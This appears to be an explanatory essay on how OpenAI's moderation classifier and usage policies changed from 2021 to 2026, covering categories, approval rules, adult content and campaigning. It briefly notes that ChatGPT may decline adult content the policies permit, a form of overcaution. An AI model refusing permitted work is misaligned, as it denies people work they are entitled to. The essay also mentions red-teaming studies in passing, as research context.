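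The paper compares the classifier with Perspective API, a tool for detecting toxic comments from Google's sister company Jigsaw. On public text labelled by OpenAI's annotators, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.80 for hate against Perspective's 0.69, and 0.74 for violence against 0.52. On Jigsaw's own dataset, Perspective scored higher in four of five categories, including 0.75 against 0.61 for threats. Each tool mostly did better on data labelled using its makers' definitions. OpenAI's classifier also scored higher on both independent tests of hate speech, which are more informative, but by only 0.03 to 0.05.

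Harassment scored lowest of the five main categories on the public test, at 0.62, and OpenAI held it back from the launch for further work. The low score is unsurprising because harassment depends so much on what the writer intends and how the target will take it.

The classifier also had biases. An early version classified "black women." as hateful with high confidence. To correct this, the researchers wrote template sentences and filled them with groups of people or objects, such as a black blanket, to teach the classifier that neither an insulting word nor the name of a group is hateful by itself. This helped, but "gay" could still raise the hate score and "her" could still raise the sexual score. Only about 5% of the training texts were not in English, and the researchers had not rigorously tested the classifier in other languages.

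### What the endpoint covers now

OpenAI's current documentation, *Moderation*, lists 13 categories and subcategories. The moderation endpoint accepts text and images but not audio, and only six of the 13 work on images. This table compares the nine categories of 2021 with the endpoint's categories at its launch and in 2026.

| 2021 category | August 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | Yes | Yes |
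| Harassment | Held back | Yes |
| Violence | Yes | Yes |
| Self-harm | Yes | Yes |
| Adult | Yes | Yes |
| Political | No | No |
| Spam | No | No |
| Deception | No | No |
| Malware | No | No category of its own |

A newer "illicit" category covers instructions for breaking the law, such as how to shoplift, and might catch some requests for malware. The sexual and self-harm definitions still use the wording of the 2021 policy. The violence category is now broader than the old rule because it covers any depiction of death, violence or injury, whether or not it glorifies them. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence.

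OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies instead of blocking text automatically. Even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful request. According to OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*, safe text in the Playground is still sometimes flagged too.

The endpoint is also no longer the main check on prompts before they reach the model. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* distinguishes it from the safety classifiers and monitoring that OpenAI runs itself. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to send a stable, anonymised identifier for each end user, so that one person's misuse is less likely to disrupt access for the whole organisation, a risk Latitude faced in 2021.

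Political content, spam and deception are missing because a classifier can't reliably identify them from the text alone, however much training data it has. "Our clinic now offers free blood pressure checks on Tuesdays" could be a reminder to patients who asked for one, spam sent to a million strangers, a lie if there is no clinic, or part of a mayor's re-election campaign. A classifier given only the sentence would have to score it the same in every case. To enforce these rules, OpenAI needed other evidence, such as how much text an account was generating, what its owner had said the product was for, and whether the claims were true. OpenAI used rate limits partly to curb spam and misleading content.

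### The misuse OpenAI reported

In March 2022 OpenAI reported that it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. Its plans had focused more on misleading political content than on spam for dubious medical products or the racist role-play. Its caps on output length had done little to prevent violations.

OpenAI also admitted that it had been slower to deal with some misuse where it had no clear policy. It did not say which cases it meant, but AI Dungeon would fit, because OpenAI had published no list of prohibited content when it confronted Latitude. These slower responses are probably the best practical argument for the nine categories, even though some were loosely defined.

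A classifier for hate, sex, violence and self-harm isn't designed to detect medical spam, such as an advertisement for a worthless supplement, and OpenAI did not explain how it had found the spammers. It also gave no figures by category and did not say whether an "actor" was a developer, an end user or a group working together. It said it was looking for ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. Outsiders could not tell from what OpenAI published in March whether most of the hundreds of actors it had stopped were spammers, or whether it had stopped anyone for political content.

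## How the nine categories became today's usage policies

Within a year of publishing the nine categories, OpenAI stopped requiring approval before launch. It then began rewriting the categories. OpenAI's changelog lists ten revisions between January 2022 and October 2026, half of them in 2022.

### The end of approval before launch

The early revisions mostly tidied the policy. In January 2022 OpenAI simplified its guidelines on copywriting and article writing. On 9 March it reorganised the document around "App Review", a new name for the check before launch, and on 7 June it sorted applications into categories with requirements for each.

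OpenAI made a much bigger change on 25 October 2022. Developers still had to submit their applications, but they could launch without waiting for an answer as long as they followed the rules. On the registration form, OpenAI asked for a description of about two sentences and a video of under two minutes, which it said didn't need to be polished. Developers also had to confirm that they were sending end-user IDs, which let OpenAI trace misuse to a particular person after launch. On 9 November, OpenAI stopped requiring registration and said it would look for violations using automated and manual methods.

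Developers on OpenAI's forum were pleased about the speed but nervous about the risk. In the thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one recalled long delays under the old system and said that developers now launched at their own risk. Another worried about spending months on a product "only to discover I misunderstood the rules". Developers had faced that danger under the old review too, since they needed a working application to show in the video, but they got a decision before they had customers. Someone asked where to send questions before launching, and nobody in the thread knew, although the registration form gave an email address for OpenAI's safety specialists.

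### A stricter list for images

OpenAI was stricter about images. For DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, it kept eight of the nine categories, leaving out only malware, and added shocking content, illegal activity and health. It also prohibited any image that was not "G-rated", the American film rating for all ages.

In several of the image rules, OpenAI replaced a test of purpose with a list of things that could not appear. The political category listed politicians, ballot boxes and protests. The deception category listed major conspiracies and events connected with ongoing geopolitical events, so even an accurate picture of a current war could break the rule. OpenAI kept the 2021 definition of spam word for word.

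Rules like these are easier to enforce because software can recognise a ballot box in a picture but can't tell why someone made the picture. They also catch harmless pictures, such as a classroom poster explaining how to vote. OpenAI suspended accounts automatically, and its staff then reviewed the suspensions and reversed the mistaken ones.

### The merger of February 2023

On 15 February 2023 OpenAI combined its use-case and content policies into one set of usage policies for everyone using its models, tools and services. It listed disallowed uses under 14 headings, many of them activities rather than kinds of text, such as high-risk government decision-making and practising law without authorisation. The new headings also covered subjects missing from the 2021 list, including illegal activity, privacy and the exploitation of children.

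OpenAI kept self-harm and spam but moved them from headings into sub-points. Researchers copied these sub-points when they tested whether models could be made to break the rules. *Shadow Alignment* (2023) includes self-harm under physical harm, with the same wording as in 2021, and spam under fraud. *RedAgent* (2024) reproduces the definitions of hate, harassment and violence, which OpenAI had also kept. Both copies appeared some months after the merger, but the changelog lists no further revision until January 2024.

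The deception category changed more. OpenAI replaced the phrase "false or misleading" with a list that named scams, plagiarism, academic dishonesty, fake reviews, disinformation and "pseudopharmaceuticals", or sham medicines. The old phrase could be read to cover a novel, but none of the listed items does. The item on sham medicines matches the spam for dubious medical products that OpenAI had reported a year earlier.

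OpenAI also dropped the word "knowingly". Its new opening was "We don't allow the use of our models for the following". The change probably made little difference, since using a model for something already implies a purpose.

Some rules about application design survived as separate requirements. Chatbots had to tell people that they were talking to an automated system. A product that simulated another person needed that person's explicit consent or a label such as "simulated" or "parody", except for chatbots of historical public figures. Under this rule, Project December's simulation of a dead fiancée would have needed a label.

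### Shorter rules in January 2024

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote the policies again. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes three lists: universal prohibitions, rules for people building on OpenAI's technology, and rules for the GPT Store, where people share customised versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted principles that were "both easy to remember and apply", The Decoder reported.

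*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, a line-by-line comparison of company and government policies, found that OpenAI's rules had become less detailed on fraud and computer security since the 2023 version, but more detailed on defamation and political manipulation. Of the nine companies in the study, only OpenAI prohibited discouraging people from taking part in democracy.

The shorter wording improved the self-harm rule. According to a copy on the website WiredWhite, OpenAI now told people not to use its services to "promote suicide or self-harm". OpenAI had removed the word "depicts", so a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* no longer broke the rule.

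The best-known deletion was of a rule that was not among the original nine. In 2023 OpenAI prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". Biddle (2024), in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*, reported that the explicit ban on military use had disappeared. The ban on weapons remained, but OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix would not say whether the general rule against harming others excluded military use. The general rule was easy to remember, but it left readers less sure of what OpenAI allowed.

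### How other developers compared

By April 2024, OpenAI's rules were unusually detailed. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies that 30 developers of large, general-purpose AI models had in place that month and counted 127 different prohibited uses. OpenAI and Cohere each named 46, and only Anthropic named more, with 69. Developers that, like OpenAI, did not release their main models for download named 20 on average.

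Many of OpenAI's prohibitions were common. Of the 30 developers, 26 explicitly prohibited harassment or abuse, and 26 prohibited misinformation or disinformation. But only nine prohibited political content, and Amazon, Google and Meta were not among them. Only four named eating disorders, which OpenAI had listed in 2021 but no longer did.

A longer list of prohibitions is not necessarily stricter, since all 30 developers prohibited illegal content, which covers much that the shorter policies did not spell out. Klyman also found that developers rarely explained how they enforced their rules. The study covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether other companies followed the same path as OpenAI. It does show that Meta and Mistral already limited their bans on sexual content to prostitution and sexual violence, which is close to OpenAI's written rules as of late 2025.

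### The nine categories today

On 29 January 2025 OpenAI revised its universal rules to clarify what was prohibited "under applicable laws". On 29 October 2025 it adopted a single set of policies for all its products. The current version, which it announced on 21 October 2026, took effect on 20 November.

| Category | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Expressing or promoting hate based on identity | Same definition | Sharing output to promote hatred | Only "hate-based violence" by name |
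| Harassment | Intent to harass, threaten or bully | Same definition | Sharing output to bully or harass | Threats, intimidation, harassment, defamation |
| Violence | Promoting or glorifying it, or celebrating suffering | Same definition | Sharing output to promote violence or suffering | Terrorism or violence |
| Self-harm | Promoting, encouraging or depicting it | Same definition, under physical harm | Promoting it | Promoting or facilitating it, including disordered eating |
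| Adult | Content meant to arouse, or promoting sexual services | Also adult industries and dating apps | Tools producing sexually explicit or suggestive content | No general ban; rules on sexual violence, consent and minors |
| Political | Attempting to influence politics, or campaigning | Campaigning and lobbying | Also deterring people from voting | Campaigning, lobbying, election interference, demobilisation |
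| Spam | Unsolicited bulk content | Listed under fraud | Sharing output to spam | Listed with deceit and fraud |
| Deception | False or misleading content | Scams, disinformation and similar | Disinformation, scams, impersonation | Deceit, fraud, scams, impersonation |
| Malware | Attempts to generate it | Generating it | Violating the security of a system | Breaching or damaging another's system |

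OpenAI therefore still covers most of the 2021 list, but usually by prohibiting uses of the text rather than the text itself. The security researcher who wants a keylogger for a test machine is better off under the current rule, which covers attacks on "another's system or property". The writer whose villagers cheer as the dragon dies is also better off, because writing about violence is not using the service for violence.

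The change to the hate category is harder to defend. The current rules no longer clearly prohibit generating a racist essay that does not threaten anyone, defame anyone or support violence. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access to protect people, and its models may refuse to write the essay, but the 2021 policy would have prohibited it. The Moderation endpoint still scores text for hate, so developers can set a stricter rule of their own.

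### Adult content

OpenAI made its rules on sex stricter before it relaxed them. In 2023 it named erotic chat, pornography and dating apps as prohibited uses. In 2024 it treated sexually explicit tools as unsuitable for minors and, as Bai notes, barred GPTs for "fostering romantic companionship" from the GPT Store.

The relaxation began in the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Klyman distinguishes such documents from usage policies, which are rules for people. Wilkins reports in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* that the February 2025 version classed only sexual content involving minors as prohibited. Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* that the guidelines allowed written erotica in appropriate contexts. But users did not always get such content. Wilkins quotes one who complained that the filters had eased for a while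 and then tightened again.

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults. OpenAI was building a system to predict users' ages. If it was unsure of someone's age, it would give them the under-18 version. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban said parents would not trust the system. Altman answered the wider criticism by saying that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". The usage policies OpenAI published later that month contained no general ban on adult content.

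In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely shelved the promised erotic chat feature after two delays and objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. That reason is closer to Steven Adler's later explanation of the original ban than to the one OpenAI gave in 2021, which was about unreliable filters. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

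The current policies prohibit sexual violence, intimate content made without consent, and sexual content that involves minors or reaches them. A love scene between consenting adults, written for adults, breaks none of these rules, yet ChatGPT may decline to write it. In 2021, GPT-3 would often write such a scene, but OpenAI prohibited people from asking for it.

### Political campaigning

OpenAI narrowed the political category earlier. The 2023 sub-points covered campaign material produced in high volumes or aimed at particular groups, chatbots that discussed campaigns or lobbied, and products built for campaigning or lobbying. This brought the written rule closer to the purpose Kim Malfacini had described, which was to stop political use at scale.

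OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* now defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign can use the models to summarise polls, plan events, brainstorm slogans and draft a speech for a person to give. It can't use them to produce campaign emails, texts or robocalls, to run a public chatbot, or to decide which voter should get which message. OpenAI prohibits messages tailored to groups of voters even if a person checks each one before sending. The company says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

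Oddly, this lets a candidate deliver an AI-drafted speech to millions of television viewers but bars the campaign from generating a text message for 500 supporters. The distinction makes more sense as a limit on volume and targeting, since everyone hears the same speech and opponents can answer it in public.

The guidance is less clear about small efforts. By the definition, a volunteer who wants help with one social media post for a candidate is not producing messages at scale. But OpenAI gives "posts" and "comments" as examples of prohibited uses, without saying how many would break the rule.

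A resident's letter about a dangerous road junction is not campaigning under this definition, because it supports no candidate, party or ballot measure. It could still count as lobbying, which OpenAI prohibits separately and does not define on that page. OpenAI clearly prohibits fake letters from voters.

### What the current policies add

Much of the current policy covers subjects that were not on the 2021 list. It prohibits some uses of personal data, such as building facial recognition databases without consent, identifying people in public by their biometric data in real time, and inferring employees' emotions at work. The October 2025 version already had these rules. They closely resemble bans in the European Union's AI Act that took effect four days after the January 2025 revision, so the Act was probably one reason for them.

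The November 2026 text goes further on automation. The previous version prohibited automating high-stakes "decisions" in areas such as housing, insurance and medicine without human review. OpenAI now refers to "actions", including transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's rights or safety. The rule would cover a program that files eviction papers without anyone checking them, even if a landlord had decided to evict.

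The usage policies now have a separate section on protecting minors. It prohibits grooming, sextortion (sexual blackmail), the sexualisation of children, and promoting unhealthy dieting or dangerous challenges to minors. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), in August 2026 OpenAI was also introducing a version of ChatGPT for every under-18 it could detect, which would not use romantic language or imply that it had feelings.

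Another new section restricts the use of OpenAI's models to train rival ones. OpenAI (2023) had already prohibited customers from using output to develop competing models, in a single clause of its terms of use. The 2026 rules also cover writing training tasks, scoring another model's answers and selecting its training data, even if somebody else trains the model. OpenAI says that training on its outputs can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. This is a real safety concern, but the rule also protects OpenAI's business, and it applies to models meant as substitutes for OpenAI's rather than to every model that might lack safeguards.

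OpenAI has become somewhat more restrictive toward researchers. In 2021 it invited them to get in touch about studying harms, but it now lists "unsolicited safety testing" among its prohibited uses. It still permits research and model evaluation in general, though a researcher who wants to probe the safeguards would be wise to ask first.

### Where approval has returned

OpenAI again requires approval in advance for a few uses. By October 2025 it prohibited national security and intelligence uses without its review, and it added law enforcement in the 2026 text. It may also grant a partner an exception to other rules. When deciding, it considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments, which are similar to what its reviewers asked about every application in 2020.

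Some of these customers, however, are governments. When OpenAI agreed in 2026 to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, it named three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI writes that it is "not the right institution to oversee government use of AI". It still decides which government uses to approve, so it keeps some of that responsibility.

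Companies that give others direct access to OpenAI's models also need prior approval. OpenAI has little direct visibility into the end users of such a service. A company does not need approval just to run features of its own application on the models. The developer of a grammar corrector, who needed OpenAI's approval in 2021, can now launch without notifying OpenAI.
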